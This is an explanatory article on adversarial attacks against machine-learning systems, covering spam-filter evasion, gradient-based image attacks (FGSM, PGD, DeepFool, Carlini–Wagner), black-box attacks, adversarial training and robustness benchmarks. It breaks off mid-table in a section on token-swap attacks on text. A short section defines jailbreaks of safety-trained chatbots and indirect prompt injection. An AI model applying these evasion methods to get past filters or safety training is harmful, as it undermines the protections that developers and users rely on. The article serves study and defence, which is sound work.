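# Adversarial attacks on machine-learning systems: the mathematics, and the roles of language and human perception

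## What an adversarial attack is

An adversarial attack is an attempt to make a machine-learning system err by giving it an input chosen for that purpose. Researchers call this input an adversarial example. The system may sort photographs, transcribe speech, block spam or answer questions. The attacker controls only the input and does not alter the system. For example, a mail filter learns which words mark junk mail, and a sender who misspells those words, or adds words from ordinary correspondence, may get the same advertisement delivered. Tampering with the data a model learns from is a different attack, called poisoning.

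The field has no agreed definition of an adversarial example. Ian Goodfellow, who coined the term, prefers a broad one. As Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, puts it, an adversarial example is any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. It need not be a slightly altered copy of an ordinary input, and nothing about it need be invisible. Goodfellow counts a photograph he took of an apple in a mesh bag, for which a leading vision model offered only the tag "material". He had gone looking for a setting that would confuse the model, and that is enough. (His family could tell that it was fruit, and apple was their top guess.)

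The definition also does not depend on disagreement with people. Human labels are often the best available guide to what a photograph shows, but people make mistakes too. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out that if "mistake" meant a departure from human judgement, nobody could build an adversarial example for a human. Whether a number is prime, for example, depends on arithmetic and not on what a hurried person answers. An input can also count as an adversarial example even if it fails to cause a mistake. Otherwise every adversarial example would succeed by definition, and there would be no success rate to measure.

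Narrower definitions are common. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) requires that the input resemble a valid one to a human. That suits experiments on images, where the researcher changes an ordinary picture and needs an easy way to know the right answer afterwards. Elsayed and colleagues use the label that people gave the original picture and assume that a small change does not alter the true class. Most of the image experiments rely on some version of that assumption.

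### Scores, loss and gradient

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It takes the input as a list of numbers (for a photograph, the brightness of each pixel), computes a score for every class, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and outputs the most probable class. The model's parameters are the numbers that determine how it does this calculation. During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters over many labelled examples to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the model gives the right class a low probability. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of that probability.

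A toy case shows all the parts. Suppose a classifier reads three pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and decides between "cat" and "dog". With two classes a single score s is enough. A positive score means cat, and the probability of cat is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Let the score be

s = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃

and let the input be a cat with pixels x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.2). Then s = 1.0 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.7. The probability of "cat" is 0.67 and the loss is about 0.40.

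Training requires calculating how the loss would change if the parameters changed. An attacker holds the parameters fixed and calculates how the loss would change if the input changed. The result is the gradient with respect to the input, which is a list of rates, one for each input value. In the toy case, each rate is the pixel's weight in the score multiplied by −(1 − 0.67), which gives (−0.66, 0.33, −0.17). Darkening the first pixel therefore raises the loss fastest, brightening the second raises it half as fast, and changing the third has the least effect. If the attacker darkens the first pixel by 0.3 and brightens the second by 0.4, the input becomes (0.2, 0.8, 0.2), the score falls to −0.3, and the model's answer changes to "dog".

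Unlike the toy model's scores, a deep network's scores are curved functions of the input, so the gradient is reliable only near the point where the attacker computed it.

### How large a change

The change that the attacker made, δ = (−0.3, 0.4, 0), is called the perturbation. Two measures of its size are common. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, here 0.4. The L2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change, here √(0.3² + 0.4² + 0²) = 0.5. Researchers usually fix a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest norm the perturbation may have. This attack fits within an L∞ budget of 0.4 but not an L2 budget of 0.4. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) writes the attack as a search for an input x′ = x + δ such that ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and the classifier's answer for x′ differs from its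 answer for x.

The choice of norm matters because it determines which changes count as small. Goodfellow compares some images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A 4 and a 9 are 2.83 apart in the L2 norm. Random noise that changes each pixel of a 4 by at most 0.3 has an L2 norm of 4.8, yet the digit is still a 4. The L2 norm therefore treats the noise as a bigger change than turning one digit into another. The L∞ norm puts the two changes in the sensible order, because the noise measures at most 0.3, while even the closest pair of different digits is 0.76 apart.

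According to Goodfellow, the budget exists so that the right label stays known, and ε should be as large as that allows. He calls it a common misconception that the budget is a limit on what people can see. Norms are also a poor measure of visibility. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of sliding a whole picture sideways by one pixel, which a viewer would hardly notice but which is a large change by any of these norms.

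### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the specific wrong answer the attacker chose. Goodfellow gives the example of a secure building with face recognition at the door. An intruder gains nothing if the system just misidentifies them, because it has to mistake them for a particular person who is allowed in.

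In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's parameters and can compute gradients directly. This is a strong assumption, made mainly to test a system against the worst case, according to NIST (2025), the US standards agency. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the parameters but can often send inputs and see the outputs. If the system returns its confidence in each class, the attacker can estimate the gradient by trial and error. If it returns only a label, the attacker can still search for inputs where the label changes. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. Papers use "black-box" for very different amounts of access, which Goodfellow complains about, but the attacker always knows something about the system. Biggio and Roli (2017) observe in *Wild Patterns* that anyone attacking an image classifier already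 knows that it reads pixels and, if it classifies animals, roughly what pictures it learned from.

An attacker can also attack a model without querying it first. The attacker computes a white-box attack on a different model, the surrogate, and submits the result to the target model. If the target model also errs, the attack has transferred. The attacker can train the surrogate on data similar to the target's. Where queries are possible, training the surrogate to imitate the target's answers makes transfer more likely.

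The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacked model gives the wrong or unwanted output. Papers on defences tend to report robust accuracy instead, which is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. Both figures depend on the strength of the attack, so a low success rate may mean that the model is robust or that the attack was weak. Weak attacks have been a common reason. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that proved weaker under better attacks than their developers had reported.

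### Spam filters and the first attacks

Research on adversarial attacks began with spam. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described how spammers were already adding innocent words to their messages and breaking up telltale ones with punctuation, and analysed the contest as a game between filter and spammer. Over the next few years, researchers showed that linear filters, which add up a weight for each word, were easy to evade. Some hoped that nonlinear models would be harder to fool, and in 2013 one team reported that its most aggressive attack on a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files worked for only 0.025% of them. Biggio and Roli recount that the attack was too simple for that detector. In the same year, Biggio's group evaded nonlinear classifiers by following their gradients, and late in 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that almost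 imperceptible changes made deep image networks misclassify. Biggio's group had come to the problem from computer security, while Szegedy's wanted to find out what their networks had learned and had expected that visible changes to the objects or the background would be necessary.

The spam work shows, with very simple models, how much an attacker gains from access. A linear filter gives each word a positive weight if the word is more common in spam and a negative weight if it is more common in legitimate mail, adds up the weights, and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) considered an attacker who can see only whether the filter blocks each message. They proved that if the filter considers only whether each word is present, and every change to the message counts equally, this attacker can get a message through with at most twice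 the smallest possible number of changes. The number of test messages needed grows only polynomially with the number of words (as a fixed power of it, rather than exponentially).

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 labelled Hotmail messages and estimated how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam past them. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so much spam already contained random words. The most common English words helped, but an attacker needed between about 850 and 2,100 of them. Words that were frequent in ordinary text and rare in spam worked far better, and with the best word list fewer than 150 were enough. These figures are for an attacker who could not send test messages to the filter. With test messages, 30 words were enough.

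In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) reports a similar gap in 2004 tests of his own filter. Adding random words to spam got 0.04% of the altered messages delivered. But when each message carried a remote image that revealed whether it had arrived, sending 10,000 messages to a single user exposed a small set of words that worked. Graham-Cumming thought the method impractical. Turning off remote images defeats it because the attacker can no longer tell which messages arrived, but the filter remains vulnerable to the same words.

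### Tokens, safety training and jailbreaks

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token into a list of numbers, or vector, called an embedding, and does the rest of its calculations on such vectors. It then computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. According to Stevinson and colleagues, Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens and uses internal vectors of 4,096 numbers. Scores, loss and gradient therefore all have counterparts in text. But text is harder to attack than images in one respect, because tokens can't be changed gradually. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but has to swap whole tokens, since no token lies a small step from "cat" in the direction of "dog".

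Developers train chatbots in stages. They first train a model to predict the next token across a vast amount of internet text, which gives it many abilities, some of them unwelcome. They then train it on example answers written by people. After that, a second model learns from human comparisons between answers to predict which ones people prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Part of this later training is safety training, which leads the model to decline certain kinds of request, and a model that has gone through it is called safety-trained.

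A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. *Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* (2023) describes two prompts: a plain request P that the model refuses, such as a question about what tools one needs to cut down a stop sign, and a modified prompt P′ that the attacker submits instead. The attack fails if the model refuses P′ or answers about something else. In the survey *SoK* (2026), a judge compares the model's response with the original request and returns true if the response fulfils it and false otherwise. The judge never sees the modified prompt, because the request may be too heavily disguised there for a comparison to make sense.

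Jailbreaks cause mistakes only in a broad sense of the word. A classifier that labels a cat a dog is wrong about the picture, whereas a jailbroken model may answer accurately, and its mistake is to answer at all, against its developer's restrictions. NIST therefore lists this aim separately, as "misuse enablement". It also distinguishes jailbreaks from indirect prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that somebody else's model will read. Indirect prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel.

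### Two audiences

Many attacks have to satisfy a person as well as mislead a model. A spammer's message, for example, must pass the filter and then persuade a reader to buy something. Dalvi and colleagues include this in their game as a penalty for altering the message, and their spammer stops when the penalty would exceed the value of getting past the filter. The person's requirements vary a good deal between attacks, and Gilmer and colleagues sort them roughly as follows.

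| What the attacker must respect | Example |
|---|---|
| The altered input looks the same as a given original | None that Gilmer and colleagues found compelling |
| The content of a given original survives | A pirated boxing match that has to escape a copyright detector |
| The input looks like a real one | A disguised face at an entrance with guards |
| The input carries some payload | Spam that still advertises, or malware that still runs |
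| Nothing | A stolen phone that unlocks by face recognition |

The people in these examples have different interests. Viewers of the pirated match are accomplices, and will tolerate a cropped picture or a strange border if they can follow the fight. The guards at the entrance are opponents. Someone who comes across a harassing image that has slipped past a social network's filter is neither. The empty first row is awkward for researchers in the field, who have spent much of their effort on tiny perturbations. Goodfellow concedes the point. He regards attacks within a norm budget as a poor model of real threats but a useful tool for basic research, because the rules are clear and the defender keeps losing.

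An attacker can use gradients to find what will mislead the model, but not to predict what a guard will notice or whether a customer can still read an advertisement. These depend on human eyesight, hearing and reading, and an attack can fail on them however good its mathematics. Even a jailbreak typed in private has a similar constraint. The attacker can change the wording freely, but the model must still be able to recover the meaning of the original request, because the attacker wants an answer to it.

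## How attacks on images are computed

The first attack on deep image networks answered a precise question: what is the smallest change to a picture that makes the model give it a chosen wrong label? Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wrote it as an optimisation problem. For a picture x with pixel values between 0 and 1, a classifier f and a target label t, they looked for the perturbation δ that solves

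minimise ‖δ‖₂ such that f(x + δ) = t, with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1.

The condition on the label makes this hard, because a label either changes or doesn't, and so gives no hint of which way to move. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with the loss for the target label, which falls smoothly as the model comes closer to giving that answer:

minimise c‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, t).

The constant c sets how heavily the search penalises changes to the picture. If c is too high, the search stops before the label changes, and if it is too low, the change is bigger than it needs to be. The attack therefore tries a range of values and runs L-BFGS for each. L-BFGS is a standard optimisation algorithm that uses successive gradients to estimate how the function curves. The method would find the smallest change that alters the label if the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point.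 A deep network's loss isn't convex, so the method finds a small change but not necessarily the smallest.

The changes were still small. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the typical change per pixel value was 0.0065, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Random noise is far less effective than computed perturbations. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable, but the classifier got about half of them right. Computed perturbations about a sixteenth of that size reduced its accuracy to zero.

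### A single step

Running a full optimisation for every picture was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found that one gradient calculation was often enough. They turned the problem round: instead of looking for the smallest change that works, they fixed the budget ε and looked for the change that raises the loss most. For a small δ, the loss is close to its first-order expansion,

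L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The attacker can't alter L(x), so the task is to make the rest of the sum as large as possible. Under an L∞ budget, each δᵢ can take any value from −ε to ε whatever the others do. Each term is therefore largest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, which gives

δ = ε · sign(g).

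This is the fast gradient sign method. It raises the loss by about ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|). A pixel that hardly affects the loss changes by just as much as one that affects it strongly, because the L∞ norm measures only the largest change to any pixel.

Under an L2 budget it isn't free, since all the pixels share one allowance. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum g·δ is at most ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂, and it reaches that value only when δ points in the same direction as g. The best perturbation is then the gradient itself, rescaled to length ε:

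δ = ε · g/‖g‖₂.

For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the target label and moves against its gradient instead of along it.

For example, suppose a linear classifier for three-pixel images has weights w = (2, −3, 1). It labels an image "cat" when the score s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ is positive and "dog" when it is negative. The input (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) has a score of 1.2 − 1.2 + 0.5 = 0.5, so it is labeled "cat". The loss rises as the score falls, so its gradient has signs (−, +, −), opposite to those of the weights. With an L∞ budget of 0.1, the attack moves each pixel by 0.1 in the direction of its gradient sign, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.4). The score is now 1.0 − 1.5 + 0.4 = −0.1, so the label changes to "dog".

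A smaller change would have been enough. An L∞ change of ε lowers the score by (2 + 3 + 1)ε = 6ε, so the score reaches zero at ε = 0.5/6 = 0.083. An L2 change of ε lowers it by √(4 + 9 + 1)ε = 3.74ε, so the smallest sufficient L2 change is 0.5/3.74 = 0.134. That perturbation is (−0.071, 0.107, −0.036), with the biggest share going to the pixel that has the biggest weight. (With thousands of pixels instead of three, the sum of the weights is much larger, and the necessary change per pixel much smaller.)

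For a linear model like this one, the fast gradient sign method is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and at ε = 0.25 the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. For a deep network the first-order expansion is only an approximation, but the attack still made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The best-known example is a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, then a leading classifier, labelled a gibbon after a change of 0.007 to each pixel value.

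### Many small steps

The gradient at the starting point may be misleading by the time the attacker has used the whole budget. Projected gradient descent, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues made the standard attack in 2017, therefore moves in small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Under an L∞ budget, it goes as follows:

1. Start from the original picture, or from a random point within the budget.
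2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any value that is now more than ε from the original to the edge of the budget, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat from the second step.

The update is x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π(x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇L(x⁽ᵏ⁾, y))), where y is the right label, ∇L is the gradient with respect to the picture, and Π is the projection in the fourth step. Strictly, this is gradient ascent on the loss, not descent. For an L2 budget, the attacker steps along the rescaled gradient and, if the total perturbation is longer than ε, shrinks it to length ε.

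In the three-pixel example, a step size of 0.04 lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.26 and then to 0.02. A third step would bring the change to 0.12 per pixel, but the projection reduces it to 0.1. The score ends at −0.1, the same as after the single step. Recalculating the gradient doesn't help here because a linear model's gradient always points in the same direction.

Taking several smaller steps instead of one can make an attack on a deep network much more successful. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) attacked ResNet-50, a widely used image network, with a budget of 16/255. The single-step attack succeeded on 49.2% of 1,000 pictures, while ten steps of a tenth the size succeeded on 99.6%. Even with several steps, the search can get stuck at a point where the loss is higher than anywhere nearby but not as high as it could be,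 so attackers start from random points. Stevinson and colleagues, for example, ran 50 steps from each of five starting points.

### The smallest sufficient change

An attack with a fixed budget shows whether a model errs within that budget, but not how close the nearest error is. Two later methods returned to Szegedy's original problem of finding the smallest change to an image that causes an error.

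Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published DeepFool in 2015. It relies on the fact that for a linear classifier the nearest point with a score of zero has a simple formula,

δ = −(s/‖w‖₂²) · w.

In the example, this is −(0.5/14) × (2, −3, 1), the same perturbation of length 0.134 as before. For a deep network, DeepFool replaces w with the gradient of the score and moves the picture to where the boundary would be if the network were linear. It then recomputes the gradient and moves again, until the label changes. If there are many classes, each rival class has its own boundary, and each step moves toward the one estimated to be nearest. The estimated distance to the boundary between the current class j and a rival k is (sⱼ − sₖ)/‖∇sⱼ − ∇sₖ‖₂. The last step lands on the boundary, so the attacker lengthens the total perturbation slightly, usually by 2%, which gives a score of −0.01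 in the example. The attacker doesn't have to choose a budget or a target, and the length of the perturbation is an estimate of how far the picture was from being misclassified.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, kept Szegedy's plan but changed the loss. In the L2 version, the attacker minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · h(x + δ), where h = max(highest other score − target's score, −κ).

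The function h is positive as long as some other class outscores the target. It falls as the target's score rises relative to the others, and stays constant once the target leads by the margin κ. The constant c now multiplies the loss instead of the size of the change, so a larger c pushes harder towards the target.

The three-pixel example can be solved by hand. If κ = 0 and the score s is the lead of "cat" over "dog", the attacker minimises ‖δ‖₂² + c · max(s, 0). As long as the score stays positive, the best perturbation is −(c/2)w, which lowers the score by 7c. At c = 0.05 the score is 0.15, and the picture is still classified as a cat. At c = 1/14 (about 0.071) the score reaches zero, and the perturbation has a length of 0.134, the distance to the decision boundary. A larger c gives the same perturbation, because h is flat beyond that point. Szegedy's loss continues to fall after the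 label has changed, so a badly chosen constant makes the perturbation larger than necessary.

In practice the attacker finds c by binary search. To keep pixels between 0 and 1, the attacker writes each one as (tanh v + 1)/2, which always lies in that range, and searches over v instead. The attack also uses the raw scores rather than the probabilities. This choice mattered a great deal for one well-known defence.

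Most of these methods are still in use. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a toolkit for testing image models. The toolkit includes the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent for L∞ budgets, and DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner for L2 budgets. Szegedy's L-BFGS attack is now mainly of historical interest.

### One perturbation for many pictures

In the three-pixel example, the perturbation (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1) lowers any input's score by 0.6. The attacker can therefore compute it once and use it to make the classifier label every cat with a score below 0.6 as a dog. A deep network's gradient differs from picture to picture, so it is more surprising that a single perturbation can make the network misclassify most pictures. Moosavi-Dezfooli's group demonstrated this in 2016 and called such a perturbation universal.

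Their procedure starts with a perturbation of zero and updates it while going through a collection of pictures. If the model still classifies a picture correctly with the perturbation added, the procedure uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that makes the model err. It adds this change to the perturbation and projects the total back into the budget, which may undo some earlier successes. It repeats passes through the collection until the perturbation works on a large enough share of the pictures. An attacker can also take gradient steps on the average loss over many pictures. With either method, the finished perturbation often works on new pictures without further calculation.

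Physical objects need a different kind of average. Someone who prints a picture or makes an object doesn't control the pixels that the model receives, because they also depend on the camera's distance and angle, and on the light. A perturbation that depends on exact pixel values may stop working when the camera moves. The usual answer is to maximise the average loss over a range of transformations,

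maximise E[L(T(x + δ), y)],

where T is a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change of size or a change of brightness, and E is the average over all of them. At each step the attacker draws a sample of transformations, computes the gradient through each, and moves along the average. In 2017 Anish Athalye and colleagues used this method to design a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle from most angles. The same pattern has to work in every view, so the attacker usually needs a bigger change than for a single digital image. Some physical attacks give up on small changes altogether and put a conspicuous patch or sticker in the scene.

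### Attacks that use only scores or labels

All of these calculations start from a gradient that a black-box attacker can't compute directly. Wang and colleagues call a black-box attack score-based if it uses the model's scores and decision-based if it uses only its predicted label.

If an attacker can see the model's scores, the simplest way to estimate the gradient is to change one pixel at a time. In the three-pixel example, raising the first pixel by 0.01 raises the score from 0.50 to 0.52, so the first weight is 0.02/0.01 = 2. Two more queries give the other weights. But Inception-v3, another widely used network, takes pictures of 299 × 299 pixels in three colours, so estimating a single gradient this way would take more than 268,203 queries.

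Attackers have several ways round this. One is to change all the pixels at once in a random direction, see how much the loss changes, and repeat with other directions. The average of the directions, each multiplied by the change in loss it caused, is a rough estimate of the gradient. Another is to search for a coarser perturbation. The attack in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) computes the perturbation on a 32 × 32 grid and enlarges it to fit the picture, which leaves about a thousand positions to search instead of nearly 90,000.

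Square Attack, from 2019, does not estimate gradients. It changes the colour of a randomly placed square by as much as the budget allows, keeps the change if the loss rises, and repeats this with progressively smaller squares. It is still a common point of comparison, but it was designed for convolutional networks, which analyse an image through small neighbourhoods of pixels. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* finds that Square Attack's starting pattern is inefficient against vision transformers, a newer kind of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

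If the model returns only a label, a tiny change to the picture usually leaves the label the same, so the attacker has nothing to measure. The attacker can instead start from a picture that already has a wrong label and move towards the original. In the three-pixel example, say the attacker has the cat (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) and a dog, (0.2, 0.5, 0.1). The model returns "dog" for the picture halfway between them and "cat" for the one a quarter of the way from the cat, so the boundary lies between those two points. Ten such queries, each halving the interval, locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the distance from the cat to the dog. Here it is a third of the way from the cat, at (0.467, 0.433, 0.367).

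That point is 0.191 from the cat in the L2 norm, while the nearest boundary point is 0.134 away. To get closer, the attacker makes small random changes to the boundary point and records whether the model labels each result "dog" or "cat". Comparing the average direction of the "dog" changes with that of the "cat" changes shows which way the boundary faces, which is the missing gradient information. The attacker uses it to move to a better point, runs the halving search again, and repeats until the queries run out. An attacker limited to few queries can compute the attack on a surrogate model instead.

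### Adversarial training and its cost

The obvious defence is to train the model on the attacks. Adversarial training does this by solving two problems, one inside the other:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and E for the average over the training examples. In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most. In the outer problem, the developer looks for parameters that keep even this loss low. In practice, the training program alternates between the two. It alters each batch of pictures with a few steps of projected gradient descent, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered pictures. The attack steps add a lot of computation. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained with three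 attack steps per batch, for which each update takes roughly four gradient calculations instead of one.

For a linear model with two classes, the inner problem has an exact solution. The worst L∞ perturbation lowers the right answer's lead by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so adversarial training is equivalent to subtracting that amount from the lead before computing the loss. In the three-pixel example, the lead of 0.5 becomes 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and training would keep adjusting the weights even though the model classifies the original input correctly.

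Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early form of adversarial training that took little computation. Half the loss came from ordinary digits and half from digits altered by the fast gradient sign method. The error rate on such attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the model still assigned high confidence to its wrong answers. Training with random noise of the same size instead left the error rate between 86% and 90%. Random changes mostly cancel out, so they seldom produce a difficult input for the model to train on.

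Adversarial training also makes models worse at classifying ordinary pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measures this loss for 186 robust models by comparing most of them with a standard model of the same or a closely related architecture. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the 30 robust models averaged 73.1% accuracy on unaltered pictures, 8.5 percentage points below their standard counterparts. On CIFAR-100, which has tiny pictures in 100 classes, the average gap was 17.5 points, or 14.0 for the ten models with an exact architectural match. The worst ImageNet model lost 20.5 points, while one gained 0.4. Some of the standard accuracies come from older training recipes, although better ones exist, so the true gap may be larger.

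Robustness to small perturbations doesn't guarantee robustness to other changes. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested four models on 1,000 small pictures with heavy artificial fog. The standard model classified 74.4% correctly, while the three robust models got between 22.0% and 38.8% right. But adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of corruption.

### Hidden gradients

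A defence can also appear to work because it hides the gradient. Suppose someone multiplies the weights in the three-pixel example by 100. The score of the original input becomes 50, but the model gives the same answer as before to every input, so a change of 0.083 per pixel is still enough to change the answer. The probability of "cat" now differs from 1 by about 2 × 10⁻²², and a computer at ordinary precision rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient of the loss contains the factor 1 − p, where p is this probability, so the computed gradient is exactly zero. The fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent then leave the picture unchanged, and a tester who relied on them would conclude that the model was robust.

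This is called gradient masking. Defensive distillation, a leading defence in 2016, worked in much the same way. The developer trained a network on the softened probabilities of another network, then switched off the softening for use, which made all the scores many times larger. Carlini and Wagner's attack works directly on the scores, and they found that the defence had only limited value. Wiyatno and colleagues note that the attack came within a year of the defence.

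A defence that rounds pixel values also removes the gradient, which is zero almost everywhere through the rounding step. A defence that resizes the picture at random makes each gradient calculation give a different answer. Attackers get past rounding by running the picture through the real rounding step but substituting a smooth function when they compute the gradient. They get past random resizing by averaging over many random draws, as they do for physical objects. Wiyatno and colleagues report that several defences accepted for one major conference in 2018 relied on masked gradients, and that other researchers showed how to get round them soon after the acceptance decisions.

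Adversarial training can cause the same problem if it uses only single-step attacks. Training can reduce the loss by making the model so curved around each picture that the first gradient points the wrong way. An attack with smaller steps may then still succeed. One warning sign is a black-box attack that succeeds more often than a white-box attack, which probably means something is wrong with the gradients. *Auto-ART* runs checks of this kind before its main tests.

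### AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard

In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, which has no settings for a developer to get wrong. It combines four attacks, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists in its test results:

- Auto-PGD is projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size.
- A targeted version of Auto-PGD uses a loss built from ratios of score differences. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves these ratios unchanged, so this trick no longer hides the gradient.
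- FAB looks for the smallest sufficient change, much as DeepFool does.
- Square Attack uses no gradients.

A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. Combining attacks matters because a model can resist one and fail against another. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* reports such a result for a face-recognition model with a defence intended to protect the privacy of its training data. The model's robust accuracy was 88.8% under Square Attack alone but 0.9% under Auto-PGD, and at least one of the four attacks succeeded on every picture.

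The public leaderboard RobustBench has used AutoAttack since 2020. An early version of its table, in its paper *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, includes four published defences with robust accuracy between 0% and 1.4% on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The choice of attack makes less difference for models with sound adversarial training. In figures Reznik and colleagues report for four leading ImageNet models, switching from 100 steps of projected gradient descent to AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy by 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points.

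But developers can build a defence that stops only the attacks in a fixed set. Testers can address this with an adaptive attack, which they design for one particular defence with full knowledge of how it works. This takes time and skill, and two testers may get different results. Croce and colleagues therefore use AutoAttack as the standard but also accept results from adaptive attacks, and aim to show the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. They generally exclude defences that use randomness, have gradients of zero, or run their own optimisation for each input, since such defences often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust.

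The main ImageNet ranking uses an L∞ budget of 4/255, so the attacker can change each colour value by at most 4 on the 0–255 scale. The table lists the top five models, with two older robust models and a standard one for comparison.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIR, Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| Swin-L (2023) | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| MeanSparse, Swin-L | 78.80% | 58.92% |
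| MixedNUTS, ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L | 81.48% | 58.50% |
| ConvNeXt-L (2023) | 78.02% | 58.48% |
| ResNet-50 (2020) | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| ResNet-50 (2019) | 62.56% | 29.22% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 76.52% | 0.00% |

The leading models still have about 60% robust accuracy and 79% ordinary accuracy, as they did in early 2025. Bunzel found in July 2026 that the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024. Developers may have trained better models since then but stopped submitting them. AutoAttack is still widely used, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the benchmark's standard tool.

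The order of the top models also depends on which attacks the ranking includes. Bunzel ranks the MeanSparse model first, with 62.12% under AutoAttack, whereas RobustBench lists it third, with 58.92%. In all four rankings that Bunzel studied, MeanSparse models score two to four points lower on RobustBench's list, probably because somebody found a stronger, adaptive attack on them.

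## How attacks on text are searched for

An attacker can't change a token gradually, so the small gradient steps that work on images don't carry over to text. Suppose a classifier decides whether film reviews are positive or negative, and it represents the word "good" by a toy embedding of two numbers, (0.4, 0.3). For the review "a good film", the gradient of the loss with respect to that embedding is g = (1, 0.5). A small step of 0.05g leads to (0.45, 0.325), which is not the embedding of any word. Rounding to the nearest word gives "good" again, which undoes the step.

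### Estimating the effect of a swap

The gradient is still useful, because a swap is also a movement, only a large one. Replacing token a with token b moves the embedding at that position by e_b − e_a. Putting this into the first-order expansion of the loss gives

rise in loss ≈ g · (e_b − e_a).

*HotFlip* (2017), by Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, uses this estimate and derives it from one-hot vectors, which have a 1 for the token that is present and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. A swap changes entry a from 1 to 0 and entry b from 0 to 1, so the estimated rise is ∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a. Each derivative is g multiplied by the token's embedding, which gives the same formula.

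The estimate saves a great deal of computation. BERT, a language model from 2018 that is the basis of many text classifiers, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. A text of 20 tokens therefore has about 610,000 possible single swaps, and testing them all would require running the classifier once for each. A single gradient calculation gives g at all 20 positions, and estimating the effect of every swap then takes only multiplication and addition.

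To see where the estimate goes wrong, suppose that moving the embedding of "good" by d = (d₁, d₂) makes the loss

L = 0.50 + d₁ + 0.5d₂ − d₁².

The gradient at d = 0 is (1, 0.5), as before. The attacker considers three replacements.

| Word | Embedding | Change from "good" | Estimated rise in loss | Actual rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| decent | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| fine | (0.3, 0.9) | (−0.1, 0.6) | 0.20 | 0.19 |
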